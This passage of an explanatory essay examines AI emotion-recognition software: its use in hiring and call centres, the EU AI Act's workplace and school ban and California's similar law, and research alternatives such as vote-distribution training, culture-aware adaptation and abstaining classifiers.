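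The later steps probably work at least partly the same way, since "angry" means the same thing whether a person or a program assigns it. Readers might give a program's label less weight because they know software makes mistakes, or more because it seems impartial. To find out, researchers could show people the same video of an employee in a dispute, labelled "sad", "angry" or not at all, and tell those who see a label that it came from either a program or a colleague. They could then ask everyone who was at fault and what should happen to the employee.

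### Is any description neutral?

People would still judge each other without the labels. Even without software, the trainee teachers saw more hostility in the Black boys. Anyone who thinks emotion software is unfair should compare it with the people who would otherwise make these judgements.

The label "neutral" can also affect how a person is judged. In the experiment with job candidates, those who reacted to failure without emotion seemed colder and less gentle. An employee whom a program labels "neutral" for most of a meeting about redundancies might therefore seem not to care about colleagues who are losing their jobs. People whose faces move less because of Parkinson's disease would be at particular risk of being judged this way.

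Descriptions of the same expression differ in how much they assume. "He lowered his brows for two seconds" can be true whether a man is angry, confused or trying to read a slide. "He looked angry" reports how he seemed to somebody, so a reader can ask to whom. "Angry" states what he felt without mentioning an observer, and "hostile" adds that he meant harm. A reader can check the first description by timing the movement in the recording, but disputing "hostile" requires an argument about the man's character.

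A busy manager may have no use for a list of eyebrow movements and may translate it into "angry" anyway. Even then, she would be more likely to ask the man what was wrong than if the software had labelled him angry.

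## Emotion labels in hiring, schools and law

A manager who sees "angry" beside an employee's name can ask him what was wrong. But if the label goes into his personnel file or lowers his place in a ranking, people who have never met him may act on it, and he may never know it exists.

### Sixty seconds on video

Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* describes how Airtame, a company of about 100 people that makes a screen-sharing device, turned to the Munich company Retorio for help with hiring. In 2018 Airtame could get hundreds of applications for a job, and Mark Gray, one of its managers, suspected that recruiters often chose people they liked over people who could do the work. Candidates recorded 60-second answers to two or three questions, and Retorio's program analysed their faces, voices and words. It scored them on five personality traits, such as agreeableness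 and conscientiousness, and gave recruiters a list ranked by how well the scores suited the job.

Gray's worry about gut feelings was reasonable, and he thought the software worked. He had a chart showing that several recent sales recruits with higher scores for conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness had done better at their jobs. But Airtame had hired everyone on the chart, so the chart couldn't show how well the candidates at the bottom of the list would have done.

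Those candidates would also have had trouble objecting. If one of them frowned when she concentrated, the program might give her a low score for agreeableness. The recruiter would see only that score, not the word "angry". To dispute it, she would need to know that the program had used her face, which movements had counted against her and how it had interpreted them, but most rejected candidates learn only that somebody else got the job.

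Retorio told Scientific American that it had taken steps to filter out demographic and cultural bias. Outsiders could not easily check this, because companies keep their training data private. In South Korea, AI interviews became so common that job coaches often had clients practise for them. The scores there may therefore partly measure who could afford a coach.

### Companies that stopped, and some that didn't

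HireVue, an American company that runs video interviews for employers, used to analyse candidates' faces. In 2019 a privacy group complained about this to the US Federal Trade Commission. In January 2021 HireVue announced it had dropped facial analysis, saying the technique no longer added much to its predictions. The company continued to analyse candidates' words and tone of voice. It also hired an outside auditor to check for bias, which Scientific American calls rare.

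Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its face-analysis service would stop inferring emotions, and gave existing customers about a year to adapt. It cited the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are, and doubts about whether the inferences held across regions and groups of people. Four years earlier, its website had called the facial expressions of these emotions universal. Lauren Rhue had found that, when expressions were ambiguous, the service labelled Black basketball players contemptuous three times as often as white players. Microsoft kept the feature for an app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

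In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, warned organisations against emotion analysis but did not ban it. A deputy commissioner said that the technology might never work, and that he had yet to see a version that met the requirements of data protection law.

Amazon's image service still offers emotion labels. *Not in My Face* (Mattioli and Cabitza, 2024) describes an open letter in which advocacy groups objected to emotion recognition in Zoom's video calls. *EU AI Act Shock* (Scott, 2026) describes a dashboard that vendors were pitching to call centres as a way to look after their staff. It analyses agents' voices for emotion and shows an emoji face next to each agent's name. Scott runs a trade publication and writes to provoke, so his article is better evidence of what vendors offer than of how many employers use it.

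If an affect-recognition system shows a frowning emoji for a call-centre agent all afternoon, her supervisor might speak kindly to her or give her fewer shifts. She would find it hard to prove the emoji wrong, because the call centre has no other record of how she felt.

### What the EU bans

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban was not in the European Commission's original 2021 proposal, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). It took effect on 2 February 2025, and two days later the Commission published guidelines on interpreting it. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* describes these guidelines as non-binding.

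The Act's reasons are given in *Recital 44* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the explanatory text that precedes the rules. It expresses "serious concerns" about the science, because expressions of emotion "vary considerably across cultures and situations, and even within a single individual". It lists limited reliability and a lack of specificity among the main shortcomings. Barrett and colleagues use the same two terms, and the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* refer to their review. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a one-page guide from Denmark's regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, goes further, telling employers and schools that AI cannot reliably infer people's emotions from data.

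The other reason is the imbalance of power, since an employee or a pupil can't easily refuse to be on camera. The guidelines therefore interpret "workplace" broadly, to include job applicants, trainees, volunteers and people working from a car or at home. The table shows how the guidelines classify some common uses.

| Use | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| A call centre infers its agents' anger from their voices | Banned |
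| The same call centre infers its customers' anger | Allowed |
| A school infers pupils' interest and attention | Banned |
| Exam software tracks where students look | Allowed, if it infers no emotion |
| A language app infers its users' emotions | Allowed, unless a school requires students to use it |
| An employer screens staff for burnout or depression | Banned |
| A shop looks for customers who are about to rob it | Allowed, if it tracks no employees and has safeguards |

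Both reasons for the ban also apply outside offices and schools. A suspect in a police station has even less power than an employee, and expressions vary just as much among shoppers as among cashiers. Yet the Act generally allows police and shops to use emotion recognition, classifying it as high-risk and giving its developers and users extra duties. Preventing a robbery matters more than detecting a cashier's boredom, but that is a reason to want a method that works, and the Act itself expresses doubt that emotion recognition does.

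The rule for call centres also protects agents less than it seems to. An employer barred from labelling its agents' emotions could still label their customers' emotions and rank the agents by how many angry callers they had. Agents who handle complaints would rank badly, as would agents whose callers speak in a way that the program mistakes for anger.

### Noticing a smile

Under the Act, software performs emotion recognition if it infers from a smile or frown that someone is happy or angry, but not if it only detects the expression. The guidelines give the example of a broadcaster using software to count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, which is allowed. The software would be banned if it inferred from the lack of a smile that an employee was unhappy.

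This distinction is sensible, because people often smile without being happy. But it leaves employers some room to monitor expressions. The Canon office doors that opened for a smile would probably not count as emotion recognition, because they only needed to detect the smile. A hotel could likewise count its receptionists' smiles and leave the manager to conclude that one of them was unhappy. That receptionist might still lose her bonus, but she would be slightly better off than with an "unhappy" label, because she could check the count against the recording.

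Automated smile detection can also be inaccurate. Scientific American describes a 2020 study in which Carsten Schwemmer and colleagues ran photographs of members of the US Congress through commercial image services. The researchers judged that 91% of the women and 86% of the men were smiling, but Google's service applied the label "smile" to more than 90% of the women and fewer than 25% of the men. A broadcaster that used the service to compare newsreaders could wrongly conclude that the men were less friendly. Microsoft was more cautious than EU law on this point and withdrew its smile label along with its emotion labels.

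Vendors can't avoid the ban by using a different word for an emotion. Under the guidelines, detecting an "angry attitude" counts as detecting anger. The Act gives eleven examples of emotions, including shame, contempt and embarrassment. Of Ekman's six emotions, only fear is missing, but the list is not exhaustive, so the ban presumably covers it too.

### Text and personality

The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of typing. The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the guidelines add this limit to match the Act's definition of emotion recognition. Recital 44 supports this reading, although a court could still disagree.

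Because of this limit, the ban covers an employer that infers an employee's anger from the rhythm of her typing but not one that infers it from the words she typed. The programs that wrongly found anger in African American English would therefore fall outside the ban even if a company ran them on its staff's emails. A call centre might also try to avoid the ban by transcribing its agents' calls and analysing only the transcripts.

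Employers may have a stronger practical case for analysing text than faces because they often need to sort large numbers of messages, though this applies mainly to messages from customers. If a system labels an employee "angry" and sends that label to her manager, she is in much the same position whether the system analysed her face or her email.

Personality scores are another difficult case. The ban covers emotions and intentions, and a personality trait such as agreeableness is neither. A program like Retorio's might first infer an emotion and use it to score personality, or it might calculate the score directly from facial movements. The candidate would see no difference, but the first version would be much easier to challenge under the ban.

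### The case for permitted uses

Detecting tiredness in drivers is probably the best use of this kind of technology. The Act doesn't treat it as emotion recognition, because it classifies fatigue and pain as physical states. Researchers can test a fatigue detector much more convincingly than an anger detector. They can keep volunteers awake all night, measure how long their eyes stay closed and count the signals they miss, so no annotator has to guess what the volunteers feel. A false alarm also does little harm if it only makes a driver stop for coffee, though it could do more if it went to her employer.

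A program that detected a driver's anger would have none of these advantages. An employer could use one only under the safety exception, which the guidelines interpret narrowly. It covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. For example, an employer could measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals if that was strictly necessary and no less intrusive method would do. The employer could not use the results to assess the worker's performance.

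The medical exception is narrow too. It covers therapeutic systems only if they are certified medical devices, and it doesn't cover general monitoring of stress or wellbeing. The dashboard Scott describes would therefore be illegal in the EU even if the employer wanted to help its agents.

The evidence for medical uses is weaker than the exception suggests. The Commission says that emotion recognition has benefits in medicine and safety, but cites only a 2007 paper on affective computing and autism. The later trial of glasses that name emotions found some improvement in autistic children's social skills, but did not show that the labels caused it. The guidelines would allow such aids for autistic employees and students who want to understand the people around them. These aids benefit the wearer but label colleagues and classmates, who may not have agreed to it.

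Ayanna Howard, a roboticist at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that emotion software can be useful without being right every time. She uses it in robots that teach social behaviour to autistic children, and a robot that detects anger will try to calm things down. Her defence is fair when the only effect of a mistake is that a robot tries to calm someone who isn't angry.

Barrett told the magazine that programs can also be more reliable for crowds than for individuals. At a conference in Liverpool in 2020, the Texan company Zenus used 24 cameras to measure visitors' "happiness" and "engagement". It told Hilton Hotels that a session with puppies and ice cream at another event had been more engaging than the open bar.

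Suppose 500 people attend each session, and 300 are happy at the puppy session and 200 at the bar. A program that correctly labels 70% of the happy people and 70% of the others would count 270 happy people at the puppy session and 230 at the bar. It would rank the sessions correctly even though it had mislabelled 150 people at each.

This works because the errors affect both groups equally. If 300 people were happy at each session, but those at the bar smiled less and the program recognised only half of the happy ones, it would count 270 with the puppies and 210 at the bar. Hilton would then drop the bar for no good reason. Averaging removes random errors, but not a cultural difference in how people show enjoyment.

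### Deadlines and inspections

The duties for high-risk systems matter most for the uses that remain legal. Among other things, developers will have to use data that takes account of where and how people will use the system, which could force them to consider cultural differences. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is the amendment, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national systems for checking compliance.

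The ban on emotion inference at work and in education did not change. Nor did the duty to tell people when an emotion-recognition system is analysing them, which applies from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Some systems used to detect crime are exempt from that duty, so a suspect might not learn that such a system has labelled his emotions.

The amendment also lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. Companies could use this data to compare their programs' errors between groups, but they would then have more sensitive information about the people they are watching.

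Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Enforcement has barely begun. The Danish regulator announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*). It enforces several of the Act's bans, so these inspections may not have concerned emotion recognition. A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the rules, which suggests that no regulator had yet fined a large company for reading its workers' emotions.

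### California's law

A California bill, AB 1883, bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states, or to collect data from their nervous systems. Santiago (2026), in *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, reports that the bill's definition of these tools includes any that collect employees' communications. The bill could therefore cover a program that looks for anger in staff emails, which the EU's ban does not cover.

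Santiago wrote on 2 October 2026 that the governor had not yet signed the bill. But a day earlier, Merchant (2026) had reported in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed a ban on using AI to surveil or predict workers' emotional states, almost certainly the same bill.

The law applies to private companies and public bodies, including school districts, but it protects employees, not pupils. Some defence, aerospace and national security work is exempt. The penalty is at most $500 per violation, although courts can add punitive damages and legal fees. For a large employer, the penalty might be a minor expense unless courts count every employee or every label as a separate violation.

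### Disputing a label

Newsom also signed a law that stops managers from using AI to discipline or fire workers without human oversight, according to Merchant. This gives a worker someone to argue with, which helps if that person is willing to question the emotion label. But in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people changed their judgement of faces to match a biased program, so a human reviewer may simply agree with the label.

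EU data protection law gives people the right to see the personal data organisations hold about them and to have mistakes corrected. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects someone. These rights work best for facts that both sides can check. An employee can use a birth certificate to correct a wrong date of birth in her personnel file, but she has no comparable document to show that she was calm at a particular moment.

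An employee can dispute a record that describes her as "angry" by arguing that it is false. But if the entry reads "the system classified her expression as angry", it is accurate even if she was calm, so there may be nothing to correct. She would have to argue that the classification should not count against her, which would require knowing how often the system makes such mistakes with people like her.

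She could also ask to add her own explanation, for example that she was trying to read small print. A manager who reads both entries might believe her, particularly if the company has kept the recording and it shows her holding a contract at arm's length. If the company has kept only the label, the manager has to choose between the label and her explanation.

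## Alternatives to a fixed list of emotions

The most cautious alternative that researchers have proposed is to record movements without naming a feeling. An employee whose file contains the entry "brows lowered for four seconds" can agree with it and explain that she was reading small print, whereas if the entry were "angry", she would have to show that she was calm. Other proposals use scales, longer lists, free description, better annotators or the option to give no answer.

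### Movements and scales

Software can now estimate action units from video, though not always accurately. The output records only facial movements, but a manager who reads it might still draw conclusions about feelings.

Developers who want a system to name emotions get worse results if it starts by describing movements. *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (Han, Gao et al., 2025) tested AI models on 332 clips from Chinese dramas, films and interviews. In one version, the models looked for emotional clues in the video and sound, and a language model then named the emotions. In another, the models first wrote neutral descriptions. The neutral version did worst because it missed more of the emotions in the answer key, although those it named were right about as often. The comparison was a little unfair to the neutral version, because the makers of the answer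 key had also worked from descriptions of emotional clues.

Valence and arousal scales replace the list with two numbers, one for how pleasant a feeling is and one for how excited the person is. They remove most of the moral narrative, since "unpleasant and agitated" doesn't imply that anyone did wrong. But anger and fear can get the same two numbers, so a nurse who saw only the numbers wouldn't know whether a patient needed an apology or reassurance. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2024) object in *OV-MER* that the numbers are too abstract for most people and that annotators may use them inconsistently for complex feelings.

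The scales make it easier for people to report their own feelings from moment to moment. A competition described in *MER 2026* (Lian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 30 people who moved a joystick to show how they felt while watching 15 emotional videos. Sensors recorded their brain activity, and competitors' programs had to use it to predict the joystick's position. Self-reporting removes the need for an outside annotator, but few customers would wear the sensors.

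### Forty categories

A longer list can include feelings that Ekman's six words leave out. For *EMONET-FACE* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025), the researchers used a language model to search the *Handbook of Emotions* for emotion words. They worked with psychologists to group the resulting 170 terms into 40 categories, including gratitude, relief, pain and concentration. They then used image generators to make more than 200,000 faces, with prompts balanced across gender, age and 14 ethnic backgrounds.

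Psychology experts scored 2,500 of the faces from 0 to 7 on each category, with four experts per face. Their agreement averaged 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.58 for elation and 0.46 for anger, but −0.02 for concentration and −0.08 for interest. Schuhmann and colleagues trained a program that agreed with the experts about as weakly as they agreed with each other. When two other people compared the program's top five emotions with the experts' for 999 faces, they preferred the experts' 71% of the time.

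The faces in these pictures are generated, so there are no real feelings to check the labels against. The dataset can only show whether experts agree on what they see in a face.

The new words also imply more blame. The 40 categories include contempt, bitterness, intoxication and malevolence, which covers spite, sadism and a desire to harm. Unlike "angry", "malevolent" doesn't leave open that the person has a good reason. If a camera at a nightclub door labelled a woman with facial paralysis "intoxicated", staff could turn her away.

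The list also includes morally neutral categories, so a defendant who frowns while straining to hear could be labelled "concentrating" instead of "angry". But concentration is one of the categories on which the experts agreed least. In a separate set of yes-or-no labels, malevolence was among those on which they agreed most, with an alpha of 0.44. The generators had been asked for malevolent faces, so the experts may mostly have recognised the stereotype of a film villain. Still, a program trained on such labels could learn to identify malevolence more reliably than concentration. The list also wouldn't help a judge looking for remorse, because it puts remorse in the same category as shame and humiliation.

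Schuhmann and colleagues reply that they don't claim their categories are universal. They want programs to estimate several plausible emotions for a face rather than pick one, and they release the data for research only. That answer is reasonable for a researcher who sees all 40 scores, but less reassuring if a product shows a security guard only the highest one.

### Words without a list

Multimodal models, which process video, sound and text together, can describe an emotion in any words. Lian, Sun and colleagues built a dataset for this task in 2024. AI models described the faces and voices in each clip, people corrected the descriptions, and a language model extracted emotion words from them. The dataset had 236 different labels, and most clips had two to four.

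In one clip, a smiling woman remarks that reading requires literacy but even the illiterate can enjoy films. The older label was "happy". The new labels, "humor, mockery, irony", fit the remark better but make her sound much less pleasant. If they are right, "happy" left out something important, but if she was only teasing a friend, they describe her unfairly in a way the fixed list did not.

The choice of language still affects free description. The researchers extracted labels from English and Chinese descriptions, and the two sets had a similarity of only 0.82 after translation. They merged the sets and checked them by hand. Merging keeps words that would be missing from a single language's set, but it doesn't show which language describes the woman better.

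Scoring also brings back some of the old categories. A program should get credit for answering "joyful" when the answer key has "happy", so *MER 2026* groups synonyms, then uses five emotion wheels to convert specific words into the basic emotions at the wheels' centres. On a wheel that puts both "bitter" and "furious" under anger, a program that calls a furious man bitter would get full marks. The score can't show whether the program handles the finer distinctions that free words are meant to capture.

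The best baseline program in the competition scored about 60%, and general models without special training scored 31% to 47%. Those models are old, so current ones may do much better. The answer key could include only emotions that the best programs in the previous year's competition had named, because the organisers took the candidate words from those programs. They then kept the words that most annotators accepted.

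### Keeping all ten votes

 According to *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026), majority voting remains standard in emotion datasets, although it often hides real disagreement. For the face that four annotators called angry, three sad and three neutral, it produces a target of 100% anger. Label-distribution training uses each label's share of the votes instead:

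$$p_k = \frac{n_k}{N}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of votes for label $k$ and $N$ is the total. The target becomes 40% anger, 30% sadness and 30% neutral, and the cross-entropy loss for this face is

$$L = -0.4\log q_{\text{anger}} - 0.3\log q_{\text{sadness}} - 0.3\log q_{\text{neutral}}$$

where each $q$ is the program's output for that label. All ten votes now affect the training. Barsoum and colleagues also tried picking one vote at random each time the network saw a face. This face would count as angry on about four passes in ten, and the method worked about equally well.

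*Distributions In, Distributions Out*, a 2025 paper, argues that when experts keep disagreeing, it is often because of real ambiguity, not carelessness. But the share of votes each label gets doesn't show how reliable that share is, because a split of 4, 3 and 3 votes gives the same target as one of 400, 300 and 300.

Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, therefore train on the counts. Their program outputs a number $\alpha_k$ for each label. The ratios between these numbers give the expected shares, and their sum $S$ expresses how closely the program expects the votes to follow those shares. The probability of a particular set of votes is

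$$P(n) = \frac{N!\,\Gamma(S)}{\Gamma(N+S)}\prod_k \frac{\Gamma(n_k+\alpha_k)}{n_k!\,\Gamma(\alpha_k)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is a function that extends factorials to fractions. Training raises the probability of the votes that annotators actually cast. The table compares two programs that both expect shares of 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Actual votes | Loose expectation ($S$ = 10) | Firm expectation ($S$ = 100) |
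|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3 | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| 9, 1, 0 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

A confident prediction scores better than a cautious one when the votes match it and much worse when they don't, so the program learns to make confident predictions only for the kinds of faces whose votes it can predict.

Wang and colleagues tested this on DFEW, whose film clips have ten votes each. On the clips that people disagreed about most, the confidence of existing programs differed from their accuracy by 28 percentage points, compared with 7 for the new program. The new program's overall accuracy was about 72%, which matched a version trained only on shares but was below the 76% to 77.5% of the best existing programs.

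*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), a study of text, reports less favourable results. Single fixed answers produced the best accuracy scores, while vote shares followed the annotators' uncertainty more closely. Developers also can't easily save money by having language models vote instead of people. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026) cites research in which such models reproduced people's most common label but not the spread of their answers.

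### Whose votes count

Suppose three of ten annotators call a face neutral, and they are the only ones from the same community as the person in the picture. Vote shares would record their answer as 30% but omit that they were the most likely to read the face correctly. One remedy is to model each annotator separately. Another is to hire only in-group annotators. For example, in-group annotators read some tweets in African American English quite differently from outsiders.

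In-group annotators are still observers, so they can't always tell when a writer is exaggerating for effect. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people assigned to their own posts with labels from in-group annotators, outsiders and language models. All three did well when a post expressed its emotion explicitly, but many writers had labelled their own posts "neutral" even though the wording seemed emotional.

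### Training for culture

Culture-aware training adjusts a program to the group a person supposedly belongs to. For *Beyond Universality* (Singh, Dandapat and colleagues, 2026), researchers in India built GCC-FER, a dataset of 23,934 five-second clips. It contains 6,951 clips of people classed as African, 6,626 as South Asian, 5,801 as Caucasian and 4,556 as East Asian. The labels are Ekman's six emotions plus neutral.

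The researchers took the African and South Asian clips from YouTube and the others from DFEW. Two annotators and DeepFace each classified the person's group by appearance, and the researchers kept a clip if two of the three agreed. Four other annotators, supervised by a psychologist, labelled the expressions, and the researchers dropped clips on which these annotators disagreed. Agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.70 for the South Asian clips and 0.64 for the African ones. Dropping the disputed clips also removed the cases where cultural differences in interpretation might have been easiest to see.

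To adapt the program, Singh and colleagues had software measure 20 action units in every clip and averaged them for each group. The program turns each group's averages into a set of multipliers $a$ and additions $b$, which it refines during training. It applies them to each feature $f_i$ that it extracts from a clip:

$$f_i' = a_{c,i}\,f_i + b_{c,i}$$

where $c$ is the group. Suppose a slight smile gives one feature a value of 0.4. With $a$ = 1.5 and $b$ = 0.1 it becomes 0.7, while in a group with $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0 it stays at 0.4. The same smile then counts as stronger evidence in the first group.

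The researchers measured average recall, the share of each emotion's clips that the program labels correctly, averaged over the seven labels.

| Information about the group | Average recall |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| An arbitrary code for the group, refined in training | 57.0% |
| A simple group label | 59.0% |
| A separate final classifier for each group | 59.4% |
| Fixed averages of the group's movements | 59.5% |
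| The same averages, refined in training | 61.7% |

The full method gained 7.5 points, but more than five of these could be gained without any information about how the groups move their faces. Part of the gain may come from the clips' sources. Neutral faces make up 35% of the South Asian clips and 17% of the Caucasian ones, while fear makes up 5% and 10% respectively, presumably because YouTube speakers are calmer than film characters. A program given the label "South Asian" could therefore favour "neutral" before analysing the person's expression.

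On DFEW alone, average recall rose from 53.1% to 58.9% when the program used one set of movement averages for everybody, and to 63.9% when it used separate averages for each group. So over half of that improvement required no group labels. Singh and colleagues recommend the shared version when a person's culture is unknown. When they trained a separate model for each group, average recall ranged from 58.3% for South Asian faces to 63.1% for Caucasian faces. Without figures for the same groups before adaptation, it is unclear which group benefited most.

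After adaptation, the program's internal features separated the four groups more clearly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced bias because, in their view, the program has captured cultural differences. But it also means the program has become better at sorting people by race, which is a questionable goal for emotion software. The ethics committee at the researchers' university was still reviewing the project when they released the paper.

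Appearance is a poor guide to culture. A Nigerian farmer and a Black Londoner would both count as African, and the program would adjust both faces towards the same average. If the adjustment makes slight smiles count as happiness, it may label the farmer more accurately but mistake the Londoner's polite smile for happiness. Labels could therefore improve for the group on average but become less accurate for some of its members.

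Developers can rightly reply that a program without adaptation also applies an average to everyone, usually that of the people who dominate its training data. Refusing to adapt is therefore less neutral than it seems. Singh and colleagues plan to use finer cultural groups, which would reduce the problem without removing it. Comparing people with their own usual expressions would avoid group averages, but it requires recordings of each person.

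A simpler option is to mix the training data. Freire-Obregón, Santana and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Cultural Bias in Facial Expression Recognition with Adaptive Agents*, simulated ten small programs that classified each other's faces as the images grew blurrier. Mixing Western and Japanese faces equally reduced the early losses in accuracy, while unequal mixtures worsened the majority group's weaknesses under severe blur. The two sets of photographs also differed in lighting and resolution, and the researchers describe them as stand-ins for cultures, not faithful representations.

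### Asking the person

People's own reports address a limitation of observers' labels, which describe how someone seems, however good the observer is. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) tested programs trained on observers' labels against what speakers said they felt. Performance fell across datasets. The programs predicted how pleasant people's feelings were quite well, scoring about 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, but only when the content seemed personally important to the speaker.

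In *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, Inoshita (2026) argues for affective sovereignty, the principle that people should have the final say on what their own emotions mean. He distinguishes uncertainty that comes from having too few annotators from disagreement that would remain however many there were. If 40% of all possible annotators would call a face angry, two or six of a sample of ten might easily do so. With a thousand annotators, the share would be close to 40%, but they would still disagree. He argues that with the few annotators projects can afford, a program can't adequately recover this lasting disagreement for a particular face, however confident the program is. He adds the moral premise that nobody should treat a system as the authority on something it can't recover.

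The argument is a good reason not to treat a confidence score as proof. It gives less support to the claim that the person knows better, because disagreement among strangers doesn't show that anyone has the right answer. Inoshita bases that claim on people's better access to the context of their own feelings, which is plausible but not always enough. People with alexithymia struggle to identify their feelings, and an employee whose boss asks if she is angry has a good reason to say no even if she is. Her answer should still count for more than the software's guess, partly because she can explain it.

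### "Cannot tell"

A program can also give no answer when a case is ambiguous or unlike the training data, two reasons that *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes. Wang and colleagues' program checks for both, using predicted disagreement among annotators, the confidence of its prediction, image quality, and whether its answer changes between parts of a clip.

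When the program answered for every DFEW clip, it got 28% wrong. When it answered only for the 80% it rated safest, it got 19% wrong. Out of 1,000 clips, it would skip 200, which would avoid about 127 mistakes but lose about 73 correct answers. On another dataset, FERV39k, about 41% of its answers were still wrong after it skipped a fifth of the clips.

The program also gave no label to 41% of clips showing four emotions that were not on its list, compared with 14% of clips showing familiar ones. That is useful, but it still mislabeled the other 59% because its list did not include the correct emotions.

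Another method adds "uncertain" as a category. *GCUL* (2026) trains a text classifier on 11 emotions, finds the clusters of texts the classifier mixes up most, relabels them "uncertain" and retrains it with 12 categories. This helps most when the confusion is concentrated among certain texts, and the researchers don't claim it beats other methods everywhere.

Letting a program answer "cannot tell" works best where annotators disagree. If they all mistake an embarrassed smile for a happy one, the program will learn to give the wrong answer confidently. "Cannot tell" can also become a label with consequences. If a hiring program often gives no score to people with Parkinson's disease, the employer has to interview them some other way, or they may be left out of the ranking.

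### Dropping emotion inference

Some critics would abandon affect recognition altogether. Mattioli and Cabitza reviewed 96 papers and sorted the objections into doubts about the psychology, about the ethics and about the reliability of the labels. Someone who only distrusts the labels might accept a program trained on ten in-group votes that often answers "cannot tell", but someone who thinks faces don't reveal emotions would reject any such program, however carefully it was made.

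The ethical objection can become stronger as the software becomes more accurate. A program that correctly identified which employees resented their manager, and showed him the results, would be more dangerous to them than one whose results were only guesses. Several of the proposed fixes could also make people trust a label more than they should, because "adapted to your culture" sounds like a guarantee of accuracy.

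Schuhmann and colleagues reply that people already use AI systems for companionship and mental health advice, and that a system that misreads its users can harm them psychologically. They admit that a program can imitate people's judgements of faces without understanding what anyone feels. Inoshita thinks that emotion measurement is already so widespread that the question is who decides what the results mean. But the EU's workplace ban shows that lawmakers can also forbid existing uses.

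It would be hard to abandon all emotion inference consistently. A chatbot that ignored "I can't stop crying" would be useless and possibly dangerous, and a blind person may want a system to tell them that a friend looks upset. Neither use requires keeping a permanent record or giving an employer a score. In both cases, the chatbot or the blind person can ask the upset person what happened.
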